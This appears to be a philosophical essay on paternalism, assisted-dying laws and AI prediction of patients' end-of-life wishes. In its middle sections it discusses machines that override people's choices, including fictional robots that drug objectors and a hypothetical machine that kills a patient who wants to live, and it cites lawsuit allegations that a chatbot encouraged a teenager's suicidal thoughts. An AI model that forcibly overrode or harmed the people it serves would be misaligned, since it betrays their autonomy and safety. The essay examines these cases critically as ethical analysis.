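The usual argument for stopping someone who wants to die is that death is irreversible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on suicide calls this erring on the side of life. An onlooker often can't tell whether a wish to die is considered or comes from a crisis, and many crises pass. A person whose wish was considered can return to the decision later if others intervene, but if she was confused and they do nothing, her death can't be undone.

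A simple test shows how far this argument goes. Victor, a hypothetical 74-year-old with a terminal illness, asks for help to die. Let q be the chance that his wish is lasting, L the loss if someone acts on a wish that would have passed, and C the cost of the delay to him if the wish is lasting. Delay is better when

(1 − q) × L > q × C.

If q is 0.9 and L is 100, the left side is 10, so delay is better as long as C is below about 11. The limit on C falls quickly as the wish looks more settled.

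| Chance that the wish is lasting | Delay is better while its cost is below |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100 |
| 90% | 11.1 |
| 99% | 1.0 |

Victor suffers more the longer he is made to wait. If each day adds 1 unit of suffering and there is a 90% chance that his wish is lasting, the test supports a wait of about 11 days. Suppose he is still asking after a week, and this raises the chance to 99%. The test then supports waiting about one more day. Refusing him permanently would make him suffer for the rest of his illness. If that suffering came to 50 units, the expected harm at the original 90% chance would be 45, against an expected benefit of 10. The argument from irreversibility therefore supports making Victor wait, but not refusing him permanently.

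The test also assumes that a passing wish will pass during the delay. If only half of these wishes pass in that time, the expected benefit falls from 10 to 5, and the harm must stay below about 5.6. For someone close to death, a delay can take away the choice. AP's *She lived to see ‘Deb’s law’ take effect* (2026) describes Deb Robertson, a terminally ill woman who counted the days, hoping to live until an Illinois law on assisted dying took effect.

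Interfering can also do harm. In *From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Cholbi accepts for the sake of argument that paternalistic suicide prevention can be justified, but doubts that it often is. It is justified only if those who interfere are right about who is in danger, their measures work better than ones the person would agree to, and the person's life as a whole goes better as a result.

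Identifying who is in danger is hard because the warning signs are common. Cholbi cites a researcher who found that even experts predicted future suicidal thoughts about as well as a coin toss. A better model would still raise many false alarms. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 100,000 users will attempt suicide in the next year, and a model flags 90% of them but also 10% of everyone else. It would flag 90 people who are in danger and 9,990 who are not. That is acceptable if the system responds by asking how someone is and offering help. If it responds by having people taken to hospital by force, it will do this to more than a hundred people who are not in danger for each one who is.

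On effectiveness, Cholbi reports a review of more than 1,100 trials, which found that the common treatments had modest effects and differed little from one another. Other evidence suggests that people benefit more from help they have agreed to. Forced hospital treatment can also cost someone her job and friendships and leave her feeling dehumanised, all of which can make suicidal thoughts more likely. The test can include this. If the intervention does harm F to everyone who undergoes it, delay is better only when

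(1 − q) × L > q × C + F.

If q is 0.9, L is 100 and F is 5, the intervention is worthwhile only if the harm from the delay itself is below about 5.6. If F is 10 or more, the intervention isn't worthwhile at all. A gentle intervention is therefore easier to justify than a forceful one that lasts equally long.

### Why defenders of autonomy reject the test

Someone who believes in Victor's authority over his own life will object to doing this calculation at all, because L and C both measure what is good for him. On Groll's account, a competent patient's order replaces that kind of calculation, so it doesn't matter whether L or C is larger.

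The test also covers whether Victor's wish will last, which is a separate question from whether it is voluntary. Arneson gives the example of young adults who start smoking because it suits their self-image, knowing that many older smokers regret having started. Their choice is still voluntary, so on Feinberg's view nobody may stop them to protect their older selves. Likewise, if Victor is competent and informed, his decision today is voluntary even if he would change his mind next month. Making him wait because he might is hard paternalism, though a mild form.

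This objection seems right, but it doesn't rule out every waiting period. Groll leaves open whether the reason patients have authority over their treatment is that giving it to them does good overall. If that is the reason, the people who write the rules can weigh harms and benefits, even though a doctor applying the rules to Victor should not. They could set one waiting period for everyone without any machine having to estimate what Victor's life is worth.

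We might also agree to delays in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the argument that, because we know anyone can become depressed, we would all accept short interventions to check for depression and treat it. That agreement is hypothetical, but people could also actually agree. *Positive Alignment* distinguishes a system that users authorise to hold them to their own longer-term goals from one that imposes goals on them. While he is well, Victor could tell a system to hold him to a two-week wait, and the delay would then follow his own instructions.

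A patient's authority over his own life supports his refusals better than his requests, so delay is easier to justify when he asks for help to die than when he refuses treatment. If he refuses a feeding tube and doctors insert one while he thinks it over, they are doing something to his body that he has forbidden.

### Safeguards in assisted-dying laws

Assisted-dying laws put these ideas into practice. New York's law took effect in August 2026, as CBS News' *Medical Aid in Dying law takes effect in N.Y* reports. Jersey, an English Channel island with its own legislature, passed a law in February 2026, but assisted dying is not expected to be available there before September 2027, according to Mondaq's *Jersey Assisted Dying Legislation*.

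| | New York | Jersey |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | Six months or less | Six months or less, or twelve with a neurodegenerative condition |
| Who assesses the patient | Two physicians and a mental health professional | A coordinating doctor and an independent second doctor |
| How the patient asks | In writing, orally and on a recording | Several times during the process |
| What slows the process | A five-day wait | Repeated requests and review by an independent body |

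In New York, the two physicians must independently confirm that the patient has the capacity to decide. Mondaq's *Governor Hochul Signs New York Medical Aid In Dying Act* adds that two impartial witnesses must watch the patient sign the written request, and that the five-day wait runs from when a doctor writes the prescription to when a pharmacy fills it. The legislature's original bill of June 2025 had no wait, recording or compulsory mental health evaluation. Governor Kathy Hochul had all three added before she signed it.

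These checks are mostly soft paternalism, since they establish whether the patient is informed, competent and free from pressure. The waiting period goes a little further. On the delay test, with a 90% chance that the wish is lasting and L at 100, a five-day wait is justified if each day harms the patient by less than about 2.2 units. The wait seems reasonable for someone whose symptoms are under control, and harsh for someone in agony. Jersey's law requires a "voluntary, settled and informed wish", so whether the wish is likely to last is itself a criterion.

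The limits on life expectancy instead address whether dying is in the person's interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Margaret Battin holds that a wish to die is rational only if the person reasons soundly, sees the world realistically and has adequate information, and if dying would spare the person future harm and fit the person's deepest commitments. A doctor can check the person's reasoning and information, but it is much harder to check whether dying is in the person's interests, so a terminal diagnosis serves as a rough substitute. This excludes some competent people who have a lasting wish to die and years left to live, and to that extent these laws put someone else's judgement about a person's good above the person's own.

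Many people who die by suicide showed signs of depression, but most people with depression never attempt it, and having a mental illness doesn't by itself make someone incompetent. Some philosophers complain that psychiatry has come to treat the wish to die as a symptom of disorder. If an AI system did that when assessing competence, it would judge every patient who asked to die incompetent.

In England and Wales, politicians are still arguing about the safeguards for assisted dying. A first bill ran out of time in April 2026. Lauren Edwards MP introduced another in June, with panels to consider cases and a former senior judge to oversee them. Mondaq's *Assisted Dying Bill Returns To Parliament* reports that a group of specialists in law, psychiatry and palliative care called the second bill "not good law". Mullock (2026) wrote in *Comment* in October that the debate was far from over despite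 the bill's defeat.

The New York and Jersey laws both require the patient to ask. A prediction that she would ask if someone explained her options would not satisfy either law.

### Protection without limits

A machine that gave weight only to L, and none to C, would never stop delaying. Two works of fiction depict such machines. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots built to guard people from harm take over everything risky, including most of what people enjoy. If people are unhappy about this, the robots use drugs or brain surgery to make them content. In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a computer gains control of the physical world and stops anyone from dying. Caroline, who was very old and close to death when the computer took over, becomes young again and hates it. In both stories, the machines follow a rule for preventing harm rather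 than acting out of cruelty, and nothing a person says can count as a reason to stop applying it.

The stories show why "never let anyone die" would be a poor rule to build into an AI, though they prove nothing about real systems. Williamson's robots are the more worrying example because they also alter the people who object.

### Ending a life its owner wants to keep

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if it is right to prevent someone's death because it is against her interests, the same reasoning supports helping her die when death is in her interests and she has rationally chosen it. A machine might drop the requirement that she choose it and conclude that it should end her life whenever that would be good for her. It would first need a reason to think that death could be harmless or even beneficial to someone who wants to live.

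The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is never bad for the person who dies, although dying may hurt and she may dread death beforehand. While she exists she isn't dead, and once she is dead she no longer exists. The argument assumes that something can be bad for her only if it affects her while she exists. A machine that accepted this argument would set L at zero in the delay test, and so would have no reason to make anyone wait.

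Thomas Nagel replied in his essay "Death" (1970) that something can be a misfortune for a person who never feels it. A man whose friends despise and betray him behind his back is unfortunate even if he never finds out. Nagel also imagines an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the condition of a contented infant. The man doesn't mind his condition, so we can see his loss only by comparing his life with the one he would otherwise have had. Nagel thinks the same is true of death.

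Epicurus's followers also argued that since nobody regrets the ages before they were born, nobody should mind the ages after death. Nagel answered that death takes away time a person would otherwise have had, whereas nobody could have been born much earlier and still been the same person. That answer depends on a theory of what makes someone the person she is, so it is more controversial than his examples, which are enough to show that a person can be harmed without feeling it.

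Even if Epicurus was right, his argument gives a machine no reason to kill anyone. Suppose the rest of a woman's life would contain 30 units of good and 10 of bad. Nagel would say that dying now leaves her 20 units worse off. A consistent follower of Epicurus would say that it neither harms nor benefits her, since she won't be there to miss the good or enjoy the absence of the bad. The danger is that a machine might apply the argument only to the good. It would then ignore the 30 units because she wouldn't miss them, but count the 10 as suffering prevented, and score her death at +10. By the same reasoning, it would count death as a benefit to anyone with any suffering ahead, however minor.

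Nagel's reply protects people whose lives are worth living, but the same comparison can favour death when the future is bad enough. Ruth, a hypothetical patient with a painful chronic illness, has 10 units of good ahead of her and 30 of bad. By this comparison, dying now would be better for her by 20 units, but she wants to live. Suppose the machine's theory of value is correct and it has not undervalued her life, as an ideal advisor might by comparing it with his own.

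It still wouldn't follow that the machine may kill her. A theory of value can establish what is good for Ruth without establishing who may decide what happens to her. Even Arneson's case for hard paternalism doesn't support killing her, since it relies on interferences that take away little of a person's self-determination, and killing Ruth would take away all of it. Some critics make a similar point in the debate over whether people can ever have a duty to die, perhaps to relieve their families of a burden. They argue that even if such a duty exists, it doesn't entitle anyone else to enforce it.

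A hedonist might object that this lets Ruth suffer for the sake of a principle, and that we would not be so scrupulous about an animal in her condition. The objection has some force, because if the machine is right, Ruth's life will go worse than it had to. But Ruth can be told what lies ahead, accept better pain relief, and change her mind on any later day, whereas someone has to choose for the animal because it can do none of these things.

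Caution about error won't protect Ruth by itself. Suppose the machine is 99% sure that death would be worth +20 to her, and that if it is wrong she loses a future worth 1,000. The expected gain is 19.8 and the expected loss is 10, so a machine that weighed them would kill her. A more cautious machine would spare her only until it became more confident. The same weakness left Anna unprotected when twenty people wanted her dead. In both cases, ending the life of someone who wants to live should not be among the options the machine compares.

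### Developers' rules and court cases

Companies that run chatbots already have to decide how far to protect users from themselves. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that when someone wants to do something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. When someone's life is at risk, though, Claude should always point them to emergency services or give basic safety information, even if the business running the product has told it not to.

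OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, says its models should raise concerns about a user's plans but respect the user's final decision, and must not encourage or enable self-harm. If a user is in imminent danger, the model should try to prevent the harm, but the 2025 text says it should do so only through the conversation and not take independent action that nobody asked for. Both companies therefore allow a system to argue with a person who wants to die and to refuse to help, but neither gives it general permission to use force.

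OpenAI goes further for teenagers. In September 2025 it said it would try to contact the parents of a user under 18 who was having suicidal thoughts. If it couldn't reach them and the danger was imminent, it would contact the authorities. Mill also made an exception for children when he argued against overriding people's choices for their own good.

This followed an August 2025 lawsuit against OpenAI in California. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and drawn him away from people who could have helped. OpenAI denied responsibility. Megan Garcia had brought a similar case in Florida against the chatbot company Character.AI after the death of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge let most of it proceed in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. By then, Character.AI had stopped under-18s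 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Since January 2026, a California law has also required companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

In both cases, the parents complained that a company had protected a child too little. Neither court had to consider a competent adult who refuses treatment, or a machine that overrules her. But the cases give companies a strong reason to treat any mention of wanting to die as an emergency. That is a sensible default for a chatbot talking to a stranger who may be a child, but in a hospital it could lead a system to mistake a patient's considered refusal for a crisis.

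### Whether anyone may override Maria

Maria says she wants to live, so the system may not end her life or steer her doctors towards letting her die, however bad it expects her illness to become. It also may not use the fact that she skipped her treatment for a year as a reason to have her treated by force. If she missed the sessions because she was mistaken about the drug, someone can correct the mistake and offer her the sessions again.

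If she hears what a ventilator involves and refuses it, a doctor should check that she understands she may die without it, that nobody is pressing her, and that neither depression nor lack of oxygen is clouding her judgement. The system can raise a concern about any of these, but it shouldn't decide that she lacks capacity. Once the doctor is satisfied, her refusal stands, even if the system is sure she would have been glad of the extra years.

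If a patient stops breathing before anyone has asked what she wants, connecting her to a ventilator doesn't override her wishes, because she hasn't refused it. It delays her decision, and the delay becomes harder to justify the longer it lasts. If she wakes, understands the choice and tells the doctors to stop, they should keep her comfortable and take her off the ventilator.

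## How well models predict choices about life-sustaining treatment

Hospitals already have to guess what patients want when their lives are at stake, so machine predictions of such wishes are closest to use in medicine. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lacked the capacity to decide when doctors needed a decision. A surrogate, usually a relative, then has to decide for them.

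Most US states tell surrogates to use substituted judgement, which means deciding as the patient would have decided. If a woman in a coma needs dialysis, her son should set aside what he would want for himself and work out what she would have said. If she left an advance directive that covers the situation, he should follow that instead. If nobody knows anything about her values, he should do what is best for her. Substituted judgement is for the many cases where the patient left no usable instructions but people know something about her.

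### How often relatives are right

Nobody can check a surrogate's decision against the wishes of a patient in a coma, so researchers use hypothetical cases. They might ask a woman whether she would want doctors to restart her heart if a stroke had left her in a coma, on a breathing machine and unlikely to wake. They then ask her husband, separately, to predict her answer. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler systematically reviewed 16 such studies, which covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers. They report in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) that surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

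Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than those the law assigned, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand made no difference. Several studies found that doctors did even worse. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median agreement of 71%, with a range from 33% to 100%. One of the studies it covers found that surrogates were more accurate after discussing the patient's preferences, so some conversations may help. But *I Wish I Knew*, which is about what older adults know of their partners' wishes, concludes that planning ahead does not easily improve accuracy.

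### Predicting from people like the patient

Shalowitz and colleagues tested whether a simple rule could do as well as a relative without knowing the patient at all. Their rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. Otherwise it predicts a refusal. They based the rule on surveys of Americans and applied it to the imaginary cases from the earlier studies that gave enough detail. The rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. (Surrogates probably beat their usual 68% because these cases were easier.)

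The rule makes the same prediction for everyone in the same condition. In one survey of 1,311 adults, 75% said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule would predict that all 1,311 would refuse treatment, including anyone who wanted to be kept alive.

Annette Rid and David Wendler set out a more detailed version, the patient preference predictor, in 2014. A large survey records people's age, religion, education, health and attitudes, along with the treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model then links these characteristics to the treatment choices. When a patient arrives unconscious, a doctor enters her characteristics and condition, and the model estimates the probability that she would want a treatment.

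Rid and Wendler considered three ways to use this estimate. It could inform the discussion between doctors and surrogates, or serve as a weak default that applies unless the surrogate objects. It could also serve as a strong default that applies unless there is a compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values. Under a strong default, a husband who was sure that his wife wanted to live might still have to prove it.

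*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,169 people, 78.9% of whom said they would want a patient preference predictor used if a car accident left them unable to decide. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported predictors, but surrogates wanted to control how decisions were made and worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care.

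In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke, Jox and colleagues tested a version that used machine learning. Their data came from a survey on ageing in which 1,811 Swiss participants said whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information that a hospital would probably have on record, and a third added more about the person's own preferences. All three predicted the participants' answers more accurately than their partners did, and the best accuracy was 70.6%. If half the participants wanted resuscitation, that accuracy would mean the model had learned something useful about individuals. But if 70% did, guessing "yes" for everyone would have worked about as well.

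### When high accuracy is misleading

Suppose 80 of 100 patients would decline a treatment that could save their lives, and the other 20 would accept it. A model that always predicts "decline" is right 80% of the time, more often than most relatives, but it is wrong about all 20 patients who would accept the treatment.

A less accurate predictor could be much safer. Suppose another predictor correctly identifies 15 of the 20 people who would accept treatment, but wrongly predicts that 25 of the other 80 would accept it.

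| Predictor | Correct predictions | Patients who want treatment but don't get it | Patients who get treatment they would decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "decline" | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Tries to tell patients apart | 70 | 5 | 25 |

If doctors followed the less accurate predictor, 15 fewer people would miss treatment they wanted, and 25 more would get treatment they would have declined. That is better if wrongly withholding treatment is more than about 1.7 times as bad as wrongly giving it.

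In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013) asked 200 emergency patients whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke, and asked the people with them to predict their answers. These surrogates' predictions were 96% accurate, but always guessing "yes" would have been 97.5% accurate, because 195 patients wanted the drug. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused.

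A statistic called Cohen's kappa adjusts for this by asking how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Patients and surrogates each said "yes" 97.5% of the time, so they would have agreed about 95.1% of the time even if their answers were unrelated. That makes kappa about 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Bryant and colleagues think kappa understates how well surrogates did when nearly everyone gives the same answer, and they prefer another measure, which was 0.96. Surrogates did rarely make mistakes, but that doesn't help the patient who wants something unusual and most needs her surrogate to know her.

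Surrogates also can't always tell when they are guessing. When asked whether the patient would join one kind of clinical trial, they were right only 49% of the time but rated their certainty at 7.5 out of 10 on average.

### Calibration and the cost of each mistake

A predictor that gives a probability is more useful than one that gives only an answer, because doctors can take into account how bad each mistake would be. The comparison of harms in Maria's case works for any such probability. If p is the chance that a patient would decline, D the harm of a wrongful death and W the harm of unwanted treatment, withholding treatment is better only if

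p > D / (D + W).

If a wrongful death is 19 times as bad as unwanted treatment, then p, the probability that the patient would decline treatment, must be above 95% to justify withholding it. In the example of the 100 patients, if we know only that 80% would decline, withholding treatment is justified only if a wrongful death is less than four times as bad as unwanted treatment.

This calculation is reliable only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the patients it gives a 90% chance of declining treatment would decline. If only 75% of patients with Maria's 90% forecast would decline, doctors could justify withholding her ventilator only if a wrongful death were less than three times as bad as unwanted treatment. With an accurate 90% forecast, the limit would be nine times.

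Calibration isn't enough by itself. If 80 of 100 patients would decline treatment, a model that gave each of them an 80% chance of declining would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't identify any of the 20 who want to live. Good overall calibration can also hide serious errors about a minority. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 90% chance of declining, and ten of them belong to a religious group that values prolonging life. If 95% of the other 90 would decline but only 45% of the ten would, the model is perfectly calibrated overall but doubles the religious group's actual rate of declining.

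Researchers often don't check for either problem. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* (Balch, Chatham and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 68 studies that used machine learning to predict how patients would rate their own health after operations and other medical events. Only 24 checked calibration, and six looked at fairness between groups. Given a random patient who had the outcome and a random patient who didn't, the typical study's best model had a 77% chance of ranking the first higher, compared with 50% for guessing. These patients could report how they felt afterwards, and it is probably harder to predict the wishes of people who may never be able to report them.

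### A model of one patient

A 26-year-old woman, S, has a cardiac arrest that leaves her in a persistent vegetative state. She has no advance directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to continue tube feeding. A population-based predictor might show that most women like her would refuse it. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) use this case to argue for a predictor based on S herself, which they call the P4.

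The P4 would be a language model fine-tuned, or trained further, on one person's text. The text could include her emails, social media posts, health records and answers to questions about treatment. She could also play a game designed to make her choose between, for example, a longer life and a more comfortable one. Developers could make the model give more weight to her medical answers than to her shopping history by training it on those answers more times.

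The P4 would then predict which treatments S would want, how sure she would be and how much she would want her family involved. Her relatives and doctors would still make the decision. Ideally, while she was well, S would have given permission to use each kind of data. If not, her surrogate could give it.

Nobody has shown that personalised AI models can accurately predict patients' choices about life-sustaining treatment. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (April 2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues said they had not yet finished and formally tested a detailed prototype. Their best evidence is an experiment by Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and built AI "digital twins" from the interviews. The twins then answered questions from a large American social survey. They matched the real people's answers about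 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

The twins' 85% score is relative to how often people repeat their own answers, so their actual accuracy is lower. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, a twin with this score would match only 68% of them. Earp and colleagues say that 85% accuracy on medical questions would be much better than most surrogates achieve, but the twins' score isn't directly comparable with the surrogates' 68%, which isn't adjusted for patients who change their answers. The twins were also tested on questions about social attitudes, not ventilators.

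*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 50 synthetic cancer patients, created from the answers of real ones. Each synthetic patient answered 48 questions, choosing between two treatments with different survival prospects, health limitations and costs. GPT-4 then had to predict answers it hadn't seen. Even a perfect score would show only that GPT-4 can continue a pattern of similar choices, and an unconscious patient has rarely answered dozens of questions like the one her doctors now face.

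The abstract *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* reports that GPT-4 did better than caregivers, but the comparison rests on an assumed caregiver accuracy of only 50%. A model with 60% accuracy would beat that figure and still do worse than the surrogates in the systematic review. In *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* (2026), GPT-4's stated confidence rose from 75.6 to about 79 when researchers gave it three of a patient's earlier choices instead of one, but they say calibration still needs work. Much stronger models now exist and might do better.

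At Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, a researcher named Ahmad is developing models to predict patients' preferences from their injuries, medical histories and earlier decisions. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* describes the project as still conceptual, with the aim of being right about two-thirds of the time, which is roughly as often as relatives already are.

No preference predictor has passed clinical validation. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, September 2026) still lists accuracy, and how to validate it, among the open questions.

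### Checking predictions about patients who die

A hospital can confirm a prediction only if the patient survives and can say whether it was right. Suppose a hospital follows a model's predictions for 100 patients. It withholds treatment from 50, who all die, and treats the other 50. Forty of those treated recover enough to answer questions, and 36 say they wanted the treatment. The hospital would calculate from these answers that the model was 90% accurate. It would get the same figure whether the 50 patients who died would all have refused treatment or had all wanted to live.

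Earp and colleagues accept that no one can be certain whether a prediction is right. Survivors may also have changed their minds because of what they went through. Earp and colleagues argue that the best available method is to ask competent people about imaginary cases and compare their answers with predictions by relatives and by the model. They also suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity. Such studies would at least compare the model fairly with relatives, and they would count mistakes about people who want to live, which a hospital's own records may miss.

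### Does a correct prediction respect the patient?

Shalowitz and colleagues imagine a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. Suppose 90% of similar men would refuse antibiotics, he would too, and his doctors withhold them because of the statistic. Critics such as Sharadin and John object that the doctors have decided for the wrong reasons. The man might have refused because he had watched his mother live for years with dementia, a reason the doctors did not consider.

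Earp and colleagues designed the P4 partly to answer this objection, since it would use the man's own words. Starke and Jox, who later helped build the Swiss predictor, replied that a language model doesn't understand a patient's reasons and might instead reproduce views common in its original training data.

In their April 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues say that a family who don't know why Grandpa would refuse treatment are still better off knowing that he would. They add that relatives, who are supposed to understand a patient's reasons, often predict badly. A P4 could also cite evidence, such as a 1990 email in which a patient wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive in that state. His family could then judge how much the email matters.

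The point about Grandpa is a good reason not to ignore an accurate prediction, but following the prediction is not the same as obeying him. Once the family has the email, it isn't clear what the model's prediction adds.

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if a patient's messages show what she would want, people should read the messages. If they don't, the model will fill the gap with patterns from other people's text. For example, it might have learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support. It could then produce a refusal in the patient's own writing style, and her family couldn't easily tell that it was based on her taste in food and films. Fine-tuning also loses the context of what she wrote, such as whether she was joking.

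Marchegiani would instead build a system that searches a patient's messages and records for relevant statements. It would show the statements word for word, with dates and sources, and separate those for the treatment from those against it. The patient's relatives and doctors would decide what the statements meant.

A search system seems a better design when the patient has written something relevant. But Marchegiani's dilemma is too simple, because hundreds of small clues may together reveal something about a person even if none mentions treatment. Researchers could test whether a model can combine such clues reliably. A search system can also mislead by missing the one message in which the patient changed her mind.

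Researchers also disagree about what a predictor should predict. Schwan asked whether the P4 should aim at the choice a patient would make or the one that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues choose her values. If a man refused drips only because he was terrified of needles, they would not withhold one when he is unconscious. That is sensible, but it weakens their proposed test. If the test compares predictions with what people say they would choose, a model that correctly identifies the frightened man's values will fail, while one that predicts his refusal will pass. Researchers would need evidence of his values beyond his choices.

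### Helping patients decide for themselves

Funer and Hempeler don't oppose predictors, but they think developers should put at least as much effort into helping people state their wishes while they still can. They quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who called advance directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". Signing a directive is itself a decision, like Bob's refusal of a feeding tube, and not just evidence of a decision.

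The website PREPARE for Your Care helps people explore their values, talk to their families and record their wishes. The DiAD app simulates what life might be like in different states of health and asks users what they would want. A review of web-based programs found that people liked them and knew more about their options afterwards, but a review of American apps found that most were limited in quality and scope.

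Earp and colleagues reply that hospitals have promoted advance directives for decades with little success. They cite a research summary that found no evidence that planning ahead affects end-of-life treatment decisions or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. Funer and Hempeler agree that the record is mixed, but think better tools could improve it. Even then, some people will never write a directive, and for them a prediction may be the best evidence available.

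The two approaches can also work together. A predictor could draft an advance directive while the patient is well, and she could correct it before signing. An unconscious patient can't correct a wrong prediction about whether she wanted to live. But a draft may also influence her. Yu, He and colleagues, in *Impact of Large Language Model-Generated versus Clinician-Generated Advice on Resuscitation Preferences*, designed a randomised trial to test whether a language model's advice changes the wishes of patients with advanced cancer as much as a clinician's does.

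Maria could use a tool like this to record whether she wants a ventilator. Because she has told the system not to act on predictions about her, it should start with questions and a blank form, and offer a draft only if she asks.

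## Whether wishes about living and dying last

Maria may fill in a form about ventilators years before her doctors need it. By then she may have changed her mind and be unable to tell them. Every advance directive has this problem, because doctors turn to it only when the person can no longer correct it. A model of Maria trained on her old messages could go out of date in the same way.

### How often treatment wishes change

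Two reviews seem to disagree about how stable end-of-life preferences are. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) had usable figures from 24 studies, and in 17 of them more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 later studies of 5,711 patients. In ten of those studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences.

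Part of the difference probably comes from how the researchers counted. Murali and colleagues classed a patient as unstable if she changed an answer even once, and they used the highest figure when a study gave several. They point out that earlier reviews relied on studies that asked people only twice, a short time apart. Among the 15 better studies in their review, about seven more patients per hundred changed an answer with each extra round of questions, though they call this result exploratory.

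Asking more often uncovers more real changes of mind, but it also produces more mistaken answers. Suppose a patient's wish never changes, but each time someone asks, there is a 10% chance that she gives the opposite answer because she is tired or misunderstands the question. If researchers ask her twice, there is an 18% chance that her wish will appear to have changed. If they ask seven times, the most in any of these studies, the chance is 52%. At that rate of error, a system that asked every morning would soon get inconsistent answers from almost everyone.

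Auriemma and colleagues found that refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it, although one pilot study in the later review found that patients who initially wanted less treatment changed their goals more often. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* describes frail older people who rated the importance of six aims over 24 weeks. Only 61% were consistent about whether extending their lives was important, while at least 80% were consistent about each of the other five aims, which included being comfortable and staying independent. The study was small, with 82 people at the start and 64 at the end. Also, someone who stops rating a longer life as important may still not want to die.

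People often change their minds when their health, mood or understanding changes. In one study that Murali and colleagues reviewed, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. In another, patients who felt hopeless were more likely to put quality of life ahead of living longer. People also tend to assume they will keep wanting what they want now, which psychologists call projection bias. Helping patients plan ahead made no clear difference to how often they changed their minds.

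Murali and her co-authors conclude that planning should prepare patients and families to make decisions as they arise, instead of relying on documents. That seems sensible for patients who will be able to take part, but people write directives mainly for when they can't. There is also little research on many of the people who face these decisions. Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring older people’s end-of-life care preferences over time*, examined 39 studies and found little about people over 80 or people from ethnic minorities.

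### The will to live from day to day

In *Will to live in the terminally ill*, Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues (1999) asked 168 cancer patients in palliative care to rate their will to live twice a day by marking a 100 mm line. The median change was below 10 mm, whether the ratings were 12 hours or 30 days apart. But the largest change in each patient's ratings averaged 33 mm over 12 hours and 68 mm over 30 days.

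On most days, a system that has to act on a patient's answer would get much the same answer in the morning as in the evening. But if it asked only once, it might ask on an evening when her will to live had dropped by a third of the scale. The ratings depended mainly on depression, anxiety, shortness of breath and general well-being, and doctors can often help with these.

The patients were not typical of everyone who is dying, because only 29% of the 585 people admitted were both fit enough and willing to take part. The average stay was 22 days, so the 30-day figure must come from those who stayed longest. Patients can also change a mark on a line more easily than a decision about treatment.

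Psychiatric News reports a later analysis in which Chochinov and Tataryn sorted the patients by how their will to live developed. It stayed high in 58% of them, fell in 18% and rose in 10%. In the rest it stayed moderate or low. The patients whose will to live rose had the worst nausea when they arrived, and the researchers suggested that relieving it might have helped. They had not tested this, but the possibility is a good reason to treat a patient's nausea before concluding that she has given up.

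A person can also want to live and want to die at the same time. In *I live my own life*, a study of nursing-home residents, people with a stronger will to live usually had a weaker wish to die, but 11 of 117 had moderate to high scores for both. A model that placed these 11 people on a single scale from wanting to die to wanting to live would misdescribe them.

### What happens after a suicide attempt

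Most people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide. Demesmaeker, Chazard and colleagues (2022), in *Suicide mortality after a nonfatal suicide attempt*, combined 41 studies and estimated that 2.8% had died by suicide after one year, 5.6% after five and 7.4% after ten. Owens, Horrocks and House, in *Fatal and non-fatal repetition of self-harm*, reviewed 90 studies of people treated for self-harm and found that about 7% had died by suicide after more than nine years. Seiden, in *Where are They now?*, followed 515 people who had been stopped during an attempt and found that about 90% did not later die by suicide or violence.

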